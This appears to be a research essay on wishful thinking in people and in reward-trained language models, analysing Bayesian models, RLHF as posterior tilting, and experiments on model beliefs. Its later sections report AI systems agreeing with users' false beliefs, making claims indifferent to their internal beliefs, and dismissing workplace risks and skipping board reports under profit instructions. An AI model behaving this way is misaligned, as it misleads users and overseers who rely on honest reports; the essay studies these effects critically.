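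These results fit poorly with earlier theories of wishful thinking. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people should deceive themselves less when mistakes have worse consequences. In Mayraz's formula, a loss fifty times as large should shift the log odds fifty times as far. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the loss from £0.10 to £5, people reported more anxiety, but wishful thinking rose by only about 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception carries no penalty up to a limit set by the quality of the evidence, and is impossible beyond it.

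The fifth experiment is also a problem for Mayraz's formula. One group started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever the bad pattern appeared. The other started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever the good one appeared. Over 32 trials, both groups could expect to finish with £8, and a good pattern was always worth £0.50 more than a bad one. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the formula's prediction, so it predicts the same bias in both groups. Instead, the group facing losses showed wishful thinking, while the group facing gains showed a small bias in the opposite direction.

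Hedging may explain some of the reversal, since people could insure themselves against missing a gain by saying they hadn't seen the gain pattern. The reversal was small and statistically insignificant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking, who have less reason to insure themselves. The same motive might explain the apparent pessimism in the wheat replication. But hedging can't explain why the threat of loss produced optimism. Engelmann and colleagues think anxiety is the likely cause.

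Their results fit Byrnes's hypothesis only loosely. People reported the danger less often, though one might expect them to report it more if anxiety forces them to think about it. People who said they were more anxious also tended to show slightly more wishful thinking. But a person who must answer within seconds of a flash has little time to ruminate. Perhaps the threat affects perception and later rumination differently.

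### Where the wish enters the calculation

The experiments measure a bias but don't show which part of a person's reasoning produces it, which could be the prior. In *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward* (2014), people learned which abstract shapes tended to bring a reward. Those who scored as optimists on a questionnaire overestimated the chance of reward from a shape whose effect was uncertain, but the bias didn't extend to their estimates of losses. It disappeared as the uncertainty fell, as Bayes' rule implies for someone who starts with high expectations. A hopeful prior can be reasonable, since an optimist may have had a lucky life, but it is an error if she holds it because good outcomes would be welcome.

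People might instead weigh good and bad news differently. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (2017) reports that people changed their estimates of hazards more after good news than after bad. Its simulation of a dispassionate Bayesian in the same position didn't show this difference. Punit Shah and colleagues, among others, have argued that ordinary Bayesian updating can produce the same pattern, so the design of the dispassionate comparison matters a great deal.

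A third possibility is that wanting affects belief after the brain has weighed the evidence. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a model in which the brain first computes accurate probabilities by Bayes' rule, then unconsciously chooses which hypothesis to believe according to how much each belief would be worth. This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is worthwhile even if his existence is improbable.

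In one of Rigoli's examples, a person's evidence gives climate change only a 0.2 probability of being real. Believing in it is worth 10 to this person if it is real and 2 if it isn't, or 3.6 on average. If believing that it is a hoax is worth 2, the person will believe in climate change. In the model, confidence is the difference between the two values, here 1.6. Doubling every value would therefore double the person's confidence without any new evidence.

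This is a sensible way to choose an action, since the payoffs and the probabilities stay separate until the last step. But the person experiences the result as a belief about the climate. If Rigoli is right, the brain still holds an accurate probability that the person isn't aware of. His paper is theoretical and doesn't try to settle whether motivation affects beliefs, which he says researchers still dispute.

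### Feelings as private evidence

David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger argued in 2024 that wishful thinkers may be reasoning correctly from evidence that nobody else can see. When people adopt a goal, their feelings about it can be better or worse than they expected, a difference called an affective prediction error. In Melnikoff and Strohminger's model, people treat this difference as information, and it tends to support whatever conclusion suits the goal. Two groups can therefore start with the same beliefs, see the same public evidence and reach opposite conclusions, even though everyone follows Bayes' rule.

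A defence lawyer thinks her client is equally likely to be innocent or guilty. When she starts work, the case feels better than she expected. She believes this happens with 75 percent of innocent clients and 50 percent of guilty ones, so she uses Bayes' rule to raise her probability that the client is innocent to 0.6. The prosecutor also finds that the case feels better than expected, reasons the same way about guilt, and lowers the probability of innocence to 0.4. An observer who has read only the case file would accuse both of wishful thinking.

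Such feelings can carry information. An experienced lawyer may feel uneasy because she has half-noticed a hole in her client's story but can't yet say what it is.

Melnikoff and Strohminger tested the model in five experiments. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, describe the evidence as compelling and report that affective prediction errors moved beliefs toward what people wanted. Using the published data and code, they fully reproduced the results of the first two experiments, after working out the statistical models and rewriting part of the analysis, and partly reproduced those of the third and fifth. They found no data or code for the fourth. In the first three, the findings held when they put back participants whom the original analysis had excluded for failing attention checks. This makes calculation errors less likely in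 the experiments they could check, but they didn't collect new data.

The experiments support the claim that surprising feelings change beliefs. Whether the change is justified depends on how often the feelings occur when the belief is true and when it is false. If the lawyer's figures are right, a case will feel better than expected 62.5 percent of the time, and her probability of innocence will rise to 0.6. The rest of the time, it will fall to 0.33. The average is 0.5, the probability she started with. Everitt and Hutter require their reward-learning agent's beliefs to average out in the same way, as they do for anyone who assigns the right likelihoods to their evidence.

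Now suppose that lawyers come to like almost any case they take on, so that 90 percent feel better than expected whether or not the client is innocent. The feeling is then no evidence either way. If the lawyer keeps using her old figures, her probability of innocence will average 0.57, while a prosecutor with the same habit will average 0.43. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but with the wrong likelihoods for their own feelings.

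Under this model, a particular person's change of mind can be justified, but that doesn't justify a systematic bias towards whatever people happen to want. The error in that bias is in the likelihood that people assign to their feelings, rather than in their use of Bayes' rule. If experimenters randomly assign different goals to two groups and the groups' average beliefs move apart over many cases, at least one group is misreading its feelings. A person may make this mistake in good faith because she has never learned how much a goal affects her mood.

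Engelmann and colleagues checked this balance in their shock experiment, where half of the trials showed dangerous patterns. If people had been correctly interpreting a private signal, the probability they assigned to having seen a dangerous pattern should also have averaged 50 percent. It averaged 48.6 percent, a small but statistically significant shortfall. It is also hard to see how feelings would have justified the shortfall, since a pang of fear would seem to be evidence that the dangerous pattern had appeared.

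If people learned how a goal or a threat affects their feelings, they would come to expect those feelings, and the prediction errors should average out to zero. Wishful thinking that depends on those errors should then fade with practice. In the shock experiment, it was less than half as strong in the later trials as in the earlier ones, though this could be chance. In the three later experiments it didn't fade, and in one of them it grew. But the researchers never told participants whether individual answers were right, so participants had little chance to discover that their feelings had misled them.

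## What reward training does to the beliefs of language models

Unlike the participants in the shock experiment, language models get a lot of feedback in training, but much of it measures whether people like an answer rather than whether it is true. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

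### The trained model as a posterior

A language model that pursued the score alone would end up writing the single highest-scoring text every time. Developers usually prevent this by subtracting a penalty for leaving the original model. Write $\pi_0(x)$ for the probability that the original model produces the text $x$, and $r(x)$ for the reward. The trained model $\pi$ should then maximise

$$E_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

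where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This is the trade-off of Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker with $\psi = 1/\beta$, so the solution is again the exponential tilt:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) pointed out that this is formally a Bayesian posterior, with the original model as the prior and the reward divided by $\beta$ as the log likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof.

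Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer. The original model agrees with probability 0.3 and corrects the user with probability 0.7, and the reward model scores agreement 1 point higher than correction. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.76. With $\beta = 1$ the probability would be 0.54, and with $\beta = 0.1$ about 0.9999. To justify raising a belief from 0.3 to 0.76, someone would need evidence 7.4 times as probable if the user is right as if the user is wrong, but here the probability rises only because raters like agreement.

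The 0.76 is the probability of an action, agreeing with the user, so this isn't yet the reward-as-evidence error. Levine's repaired planner likewise favors actions that earn more reward while keeping its forecasts accurate. The reward here also depends on what the model writes, not on whether the user is right, so it isn't a payoff for a state of the world.

A language model uses the same probabilities for forecasting and acting. Before reward training, the probability of the next word is a forecast of what a human writer would put there, and researchers often infer a model's beliefs from it. After reward training, that probability also reflects what the reward model scores highly. To find out whether the language model's beliefs have changed too, researchers need another way to measure them.

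Real training only approximates the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that adding an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues mention that their account doesn't yet explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the original model during RLHF. The tilt produces this pattern if the original model's rewards have a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average reward then rises by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a divergence of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, so the gain is $\sigma$ times the square root of twice the divergence. But this calculation compares finished models with different values of $\beta$, and a model partway through training may not follow the same curve.

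### Which way the reward pushes

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the same formula to study sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. If the original model agrees with probability $p$, the tilt changes that probability by

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{m_1 - m_0}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average over correcting ones. In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 1) / 2.92, or 0.46. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the original model is nearly certain to give one kind of answer. If it agreed with a probability of only 0.001, the same reward would raise this to 0.007. A taste for agreement therefore does the most damage on questions where the original model wavered.

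Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken view. They added such a view to factual questions, generated 64 answers per question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They also had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on questions where the reward favoured it and reduced agreement on the others.

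Optimising for reward can thus make a model's answers more or less truthful, depending on the reward. But these are all measurements of answers, and a model can agree with a user while still representing the user's claim as false.

### Claims that drift away from belief

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, did test reward training and compared what models claimed with an estimate of what they believed. Their title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth. In their main experiment, a model acts as a shopping assistant for a user who wants a certain feature, such as 5G. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. They compared Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction:

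| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed it was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To estimate the model's belief, Liang and colleagues asked it about the same feature in a multiple-choice question and read the probability it gave to each option. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between this probability and the model's yes/no claim. The index is 0 if the claims track belief perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated to it. RLHF raised it by 0.285. They conclude that the model became uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

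The index also rises if a model needs less confidence before it says yes, which weakens it as evidence for that conclusion. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The index is 0.13 if the model says yes whenever its belief exceeds 0.5, and 0.62 if it says yes whenever its belief exceeds 0.05, although its claims depend entirely on its beliefs in both cases. Liang and colleagues found that RLHF increased positive claims most where belief was low, which a lower threshold would also produce.

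Second, a correlation ignores the overall level of belief. If RLHF had raised every belief by 0.1, the index would have stayed the same. The multiple-choice probabilities also come from the network that RLHF altered, so they aren't an independent record of what it represents as true. The experiment clearly shows that reward training can weaken the link between a model's claims and its multiple-choice probabilities, but it gives less evidence about whether those probabilities moved too.

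*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looked for the same separation inside models. When Meta updated Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, it kept the original network and changed the later training. Sycophancy fell roughly tenfold, but the internal components involved in both sycophancy and lying hardly changed. In a more controlled test, the researchers trained two smaller models against sycophancy using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Sycophancy fell from 28 to 2 percent in Mistral-7B and from 52 to 28 percent in Gemma-2-2B.

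The researchers also trained detectors to recognise sycophancy from a model's internal activity and tested them on lies, and vice versa. The detectors worked about as well after preference training as before. This suggests that preference training can change behaviour a great deal while leaving intact the signals that accompany a false statement. But the researchers scored the detectors on whether they ranked cases correctly, and that measure, like a correlation, does not change if every score shifts by the same amount.

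### Probes for what a model represents as true

Researchers can measure such a shift with a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate true from false statements using a network's internal activity. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, and set the scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They then gave models the personas of historical figures and tested claims that those figures would have accepted but that are now known to be false. For Charles Darwin, one was that light travels through an invisible "luminiferous aether".

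Telling a model to be Darwin, or giving it examples of his answers, changed what it said but had little effect on what it represented as true. The effects of training varied widely in size. The table shows how far false claims moved towards the "true" end of the scale, and how often Llama 3.3 70B defended such claims when challenged or relied on them in later reasoning.

| Training | Shift, Llama 3.3 70B | Shift, Qwen 3 8B | Defended (Llama) | Used in reasoning (Llama) |
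|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 0.04 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 0.09 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 0.15 | 56% | 82% |

Character training first applies DPO to pairs of answers in which the better one fits a written description of the character, then fine-tunes the model on self-descriptions. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. The shifts in the last row are for different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

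None of these methods trains a model against a reward model. DPO comes closest, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the fine-tuning that follows it. The results do show that later training can change more than what a model says. Behaviour was also a poor guide to the size of the internal change, since character training led the model to defend its claims slightly more often than emergent misalignment did, but produced less than half the internal shift. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that a probe might respond to how likely a statement is to appear in text, or how well it fits its context, instead of whether it is true.

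### Following features through reinforcement learning

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked a model's internal activity through reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that do better than the average for that problem. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity down into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They fitted one autoencoder to the original model and all its later versions together, so that a given feature meant the same thing throughout.

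The changes were small and gradual, and they were largest near the model's output. Most of the substantial ones involved about ten features. The features that grew stronger mainly marked arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and other formatting. When Du and colleagues added these features to the original model's activity, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the trained model. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, although a further 2,000 training steps raised it from 30 to 41 percent.

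They also examined 29 problems that a related model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve each one at least once in 64 attempts. This fits the view that training makes some existing answers more probable but can't produce an answer that had zero probability before.

The study is weak evidence about beliefs, because Du and colleagues rewarded correct answers and didn't look for features that represent truth. A reward that conflicts with the truth might change quite different features.

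### A game with an exact Bayesian answer

With ordinary language models, researchers rarely know what the right belief would be. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, solved this by training small models from scratch on a text game. In one version, the player has to open a chest with a key or a hammer. If the lock is normal, the key works on 80 percent of tries and the hammer never does. In 5 percent of cases someone has changed the lock, so that only the hammer works. After $k$ failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

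$$P(\text{changed} \mid k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

which is 0.21 after one failure and 0.57 after two.

The models learned from 9 million games by a scripted player that picked the hammer with this probability. They then trained with reinforcement learning, again using GRPO but without a penalty for diverging from the original model, and received a reward of 1 for finishing in time. On the last try, the key wins with probability 0.8 times the chance that the lock is normal, so the hammer is the better choice once the probability of a changed lock exceeds 0.44.

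| How often the lock changes | Failures | Probability that it has changed | Chooses hammer, before | Chooses hammer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Before reinforcement learning, a model's choices matched the Bayesian probabilities almost perfectly, but only because the scripted player happened to divide its choices that way. That is a poor way to play, since a player who is 57 percent sure that the lock has changed should use the hammer every time. After reinforcement learning, the choices no longer matched the probabilities, but the model played better, closing 74 to 95 percent of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that reward made the model's beliefs overconfident.

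Reward could also push choices away from the better option. In another set of runs, the scripted player switched to the hammer early in only a small share of games. When this switch made up 1 in 232 decisions or fewer in the training games, no run learned it within the usual amount of training. Reinforcement learning instead cut the already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. The hammer had succeeded too rarely for training to reinforce it, although it looked as if the model was growing surer of the key. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch.

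Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested reward training directly, on a problem with a known right answer, but measured only the probabilities of actions. Their results therefore don't show whether a model that picks the hammer 77 percent of the time after training still represents the chance of a changed lock as 57 percent.

### A benchmark that can't see wishful thinking

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked for probabilities directly. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked 16 models in separate prompts for the probability of success and the probability of failure, both from 0 to 100. Their score is

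$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) - \big(100 - P(\text{failure})\big) = P(\text{success}) + P(\text{failure}) - 100$$

They call models with positive scores optimistic and those with negative scores pessimistic. Fourteen models were optimistic, with scores up to 16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were pessimistic, at −5.1 and −7.7.

However, the score stays the same if success and failure swap places. A model scores +15 whether it gives success 70 and failure 45 or the reverse. The score measures how far the two probabilities together are above or below 100 percent, and a high total could come from a habit of giving high numbers to whatever outcome a question mentions. The score also misses wishful thinking in an agent that follows Mayraz's formula. Such an agent always scores 0, however strong its bias, because its probabilities still add up to 100 percent. Cho and Koshiyama's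 opening example, a start-up with a 70 percent chance of success and a 15 percent chance of failure, scores −15 and would count as pessimistic.

Their appendix gives the two parts separately for six models, from a smaller set of runs. The last column here is the difference between the parts, which does depend on which outcome is good:

| Model | P(success) − 50 | P(failure) − 50 | Skew | P(success) − P(failure) |
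|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +7.3 | +5.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.2 | +5.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.2 | +6.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +3.8 | +1.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | −1.9 | +5.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.6 | −1.1 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

GPT-5.4 counts as optimistic although it gives failure a slightly higher probability than success. Haiku and Gemini Pro also count as optimistic, yet they lean towards failure slightly more than Sonnet, which counts as pessimistic. Cho and Koshiyama recognise part of the problem, since they describe GPT-5.4-mini as inflating both probabilities rather than as truly optimistic. The difference in the last column can't prove wishfulness either, because nobody knows how often the student in the scenario would pass. It only allows comparisons between models that answered the same questions.

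The benchmark also compares 11 models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. The score fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models. It rose by 54 points in one Gemma model and fell by 3 in one Mistral model. So this training changes how models use probabilities, and the direction seems to depend on how the developer does it. But the training usually combines supervised fine-tuning with learning from preferences, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The combined score also doesn't show whether Llama's training raised the probability of success, of failure or of both.

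### Payoff-change tests on language models

A payoff-change test on a language model, like one on people, needs payoffs set at random, and the model needs to be told this. Each outcome should be the good one in half of the trials, and the model should give a separate probability for each, so that a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high cancels out. Repeating the prompts would show how much the answers vary by chance. To learn what reward training does, the experimenter would also need to test the same model before and after training.

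In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) ran a test that meets several of these requirements. They turned records from 20 datasets into 200 short case descriptions, such as a student who might drop out. Six small Gemma and Qwen models first estimated the probability of the event from the description alone. In a fresh prompt, each model saw the same description along with a decision to make, such as whether to offer the student support, and the penalties for deciding wrongly. It then estimated the probability again. They varied the penalties in five ways and the wording in eight.

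When the models answered without reasoning first, their probabilities changed by 0.16 to 0.24 more than chance variation would explain, even though the evidence was identical. This is a large failure of the payoff-change test, but it doesn't establish wishful thinking, because the measure ignores direction. If missing a dropout is penalized ten times as heavily as giving unnecessary support, one model might raise its estimate of the dropout risk because the stakes are high, while another lowers it because a dropout would be unwelcome, and both changes would count the same. In the basic version of the task, a correct decision carries no penalty whichever outcome occurs, so it isn't clear which outcome wishful thinking would favor. Part of the change may also come simply from adding a decision to the prompt. The models had already gone through instruction training, and the study didn't compare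 them before and after reinforcement learning.

Larger models seem better at keeping their beliefs steady when the stakes change. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked various models 16 questions about each of 500 cases, drawn from kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and social science experiments. Some questions asked for probabilities, and others for decisions under different costs or betting odds. For the most capable models, a single number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, predicted the answers well. This would be difficult if their beliefs swung widely with the stakes.

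The main analysis could still miss a steady bias, because it fits a separate baseline to each question. A stricter version used the same baseline for all costs and odds and still accurately predicted the most capable models' decisions, even for kinds of wording and subjects it hadn't been fitted to. This makes a strong bias less likely, but Smolin and Wilder didn't test for one directly.

In a third experiment, the models' judgments shifted in one direction, towards dismissing risk. Eric So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, had eight models review company documents with ambiguous warning signs, such as a growing number of workplace accidents. An instruction to maximise profit raised the rate at which the models dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and lowered the rate at which they recommended informing the board from 74.4 to 60.5 percent. The models also rated the same risks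 as less severe. According to So, the instruction therefore changed what the models perceived and not just what they reported.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the employer receiving the report may want the severity rating itself to be low. The instruction's effect may also not depend on profit, since asking for "sound business judgment" had about the same effect (7.2 points, in a follow-up with four of the models). A safety goal had almost no effect. In any case, So changed the prompt and didn't train the models on reward. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), which also used prompts, repeated four studies of political reasoning with ten models and found that models without an assigned persona didn't show the human pattern.

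None of these experiments varies the rewards during training and then measures beliefs with a direction. The chest game would make this fairly easy. An experimenter could train two copies of one model, doubling the reward for opening the chest with the key in one copy and with the hammer in the other. After two failures, the first copy should keep trying the key and the second should switch to the hammer. The game's transcripts include the result of every attempt, so the experimenter could also read each copy's forecast of the chance that the key will fail again. The right forecast is about 65 percent for both copies. If the copy rewarded more for using the hammer gave a higher figure than the other, reward would have changed its beliefs about the lock as well as its choice of tool.

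## Telling an agent's beliefs apart from its wants

The payoff-change test compares an agent's probabilities under different payoffs, so an experimenter first has to measure those probabilities. Many agents don't store them in a readable form, and an agent's reports of them may be inaccurate. The remaining evidence is the agent's choices, but these depend on both its beliefs and its wants.

The essay *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who fund malaria prevention. Both think that AI alignment research has a 0.001 percent chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. April then raises her estimate of the chance to 10 percent. Autumn keeps her estimate but decides that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Each now values the research at a billion lives, so both switch their funding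 to it. Their donations are the same, even though April changed her mind about the world and Autumn changed her mind about what matters.

### Two descriptions of the same preferences

The problem goes deeper in a theory of choice developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, introduces to economists. In this theory, a person ranks propositions, such as "I go for a swim", by how good it would be if they were true. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Bolker proved that a person's preferences don't fix the probabilities $P$ and utilities $U$ uniquely. The following numbers represent the same preferences:

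$$P'(A) = P(A)\,[\,c\,U(A) + d\,] \qquad\qquad U'(A) = \frac{a\,U(A) + b}{c\,U(A) + d}$$

The constants must satisfy $ad - bc > 0$, and the new probabilities must be positive and sum to 1. Under these conditions $U'$ increases with $U$, so the ranking stays the same.

Take two equally probable states with utilities of 0.5 and −0.5, and set $a = c = d = 1$ and $b = 0$:

| State | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
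|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1/3 |
| Bad | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −1 |

The average utility is 0 in both descriptions. The first person thinks the two states are equally likely, while the second thinks the good state is more likely but cares more about the bad one. Choosing other values of $c$ between −2 and 2 can give the good state any probability between 0 and 1.

An observer can redescribe the agent in the casino in the same way. Suppose the agent is equally likely to pull the lever or leave, and gives the machine a 0.5 chance of being loose. The observer multiplies the probability of each case by $1 + 2U$, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and divides each utility by $1 + 2U$. Pulling the lever is now worth 0.115 instead of 0.15 if the machine is loose, and −0.5 instead of −0.25 if it is tight. The chance that the machine is loose, given that the agent pulls,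 rises from 0.5 to 0.72, so pulling is worth −0.056 overall. Leaving is still worth 0, so the agent still leaves.

One response is that the division between belief and desire is partly a convention. The essay about April and Autumn points out, for example, that professional traders often price assets as if losses were more probable than they are, because this simplifies the mathematics. If the division were always a free choice, it would be hard to accuse any agent of treating reward as evidence, since the same preferences could be described as either wishful or sober.

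### What restores the division

Leonard Savage's theory, which economists use more often, determines the probabilities by adding more choices. Suppose one bet pays a coin if the machine is loose and another pays a coin if it is tight. An agent that thinks loose and tight are equally likely won't care which bet it gets. An agent that is 75 percent sure the machine is loose should prefer the first bet, unless a coin is worth at least three times as much to it when the machine is tight. Savage rules out this exception by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state.

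Savage's theory also needs states whose probabilities don't depend on what the agent does. This excludes the second description of the casino, in which the machine is more likely to be loose if the agent pulls the lever. Broome explains that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory determines probabilities less precisely because it does without Savage's artificial bets. Jeffrey saw this as an advantage, since some of those bets would be causally impossible, such as one that makes tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. Even in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the probabilities are unique if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any $c$ other than zero would then make some probabilities negative.

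Side bets would distinguish April from Autumn. If someone offered each 100 dollars for every dollar staked on the research working, April should accept and Autumn should refuse. But Savage's assumption can fail, for example when an extra coin matters less to someone who is already winning. Barron's participants had this kind of reason to under-report the chance of the state that paid their bonus.

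Evidence seems to offer another way to separate beliefs from wants. A comment on the essay describes a founder whose start-up has a 10 percent chance of earning 9 billion dollars. The founder would rather think of this as a 90 percent chance of earning 1 billion, which has the same average. Then evidence arrives that is twice as likely if the start-up will succeed as if it will fail. The true chance rises to 18 percent, so the average rises from 0.9 to 1.64 billion. The founder's 90 percent rises only to 95 percent, but it would have to reach 164 percent to give the same average.

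This refutes a swap that changes only the start-up's numbers, but not the full transformation, which also changes the utility of every alternative. With constants chosen to turn 10 percent into 90, an alternative that was worth 1.64 gets a new utility of 0.947, exactly what the start-up is worth after the evidence. Every comparison comes out as before. So an observer also needs something with a known value to compare against, such as a prize that is worth the same in every state. Reinforcement learning researchers have an advantage here over researchers who study people, because they know the reward function.

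### Solving for the world model

Knowing an agent's reward is often not enough to recover its world model from its values, since different world models can yield the same values (value equivalence). But an agent trained on many goals has a set of Q-values for each goal, all for the same world. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) infer a world model from these Q-values with a method they call P-learning.

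The value of an action is an average over the states it might lead to. For a goal $g$,

$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,M_g(s'), \qquad M_g(s') = r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')$$

Q-learning adjusts the values until this equation holds for a given world. P-learning instead keeps the values fixed and adjusts the probabilities. Each goal adds one equation with the same unknowns, so each state and action has a linear system, $MP = Q$, where $M$ has a row for every goal and a column for every state.

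Suppose an action leads to one of three final states, which pay 1, 2 and 4 at every step from then on. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give an average of 2.2, but so do 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Letcher and colleagues prove that in cases like this, knowing the Q-values for every policy and every discount factor wouldn't reveal which probabilities the agent believes. Q-values for a second goal that rewards only the middle state would, because the action would be worth twice as much under the second set of probabilities.

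For a small world, P-learning starts from a guess $P_0$ and repeatedly reduces the gap between the two sides of the equation. It converges to

$$P_\infty = M^{+}Q + (I - M^{+}M)\,P_0$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$, which acts as an inverse as far as one exists. The first term is what the values determine. The second is whatever remains of the guess because no goal bears on it.

The number of goals needed depends on whether the world involves chance. In a finite world without chance, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. Each action has a single result, so P-learning only has to find the state whose value matches, and two states rarely have exactly the same value. The maze with the cheese is an exception, but adding a little random noise to the reward of each square breaks the ties. In a finite world with chance, the theorem requires goals that span the states,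 meaning that their reward functions can be combined to produce any other. This takes at least as many goals as states, and even then there are rare exceptions for particular policies and discount factors. Small errors in the Q-values cause proportional errors in the recovered probabilities, but the factor can be large.

Letcher and colleagues tested this in three versions of FourRooms, a grid of 68 squares. They trained agents on some goals, extracted a world model, and used it to plan for two goals the agents had never seen.

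| Version | Role of chance | Training goals | Result on the new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | None | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Half of all moves turn 90 degrees to one side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Four squares send the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The single goal in the first version included random noise of the kind just described. In the windy version, the researchers built into the method the constraint that a move can only end on the same square or a neighbouring one. This leaves five unknown probabilities, which can be determined from four goals and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. In the teleporting version, the method did better than the theorem guarantees, since the guarantee requires 68 goals.

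The method also worked on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. With only four goals, all fingertip positions, the extracted model was accurate enough to plan for target speeds, even though the agent's Q-values were quite inaccurate. Across 42 network sizes, the rank correlation between the agent's performance and the accuracy of its model was 0.98. A larger network may improve both, so this correlation doesn't show that an accurate model causes good performance.

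An experiment with MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, comes close to a payoff-change test. The researchers trained one agent to reach certain positions and another to reach certain speeds. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. If reward had distorted the models, the two different rewards should have distorted them differently. The errors the models share may come from the extraction, which used the same kind of network for both.

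Letcher and colleagues didn't test an agent with wishful values, but their equation implies what P-learning would infer from one. The planner that assumes success has a gamble that pays 4 with a probability of 0.1. The gamble's expected value is 0.4, but the planner values it at 1.85. P-learning would solve for the probability that makes 1.85 the expected value and return a 46 percent chance of winning. This matches neither the 10 percent in the planner's world model nor the 86 percent it forecasts after assuming success.

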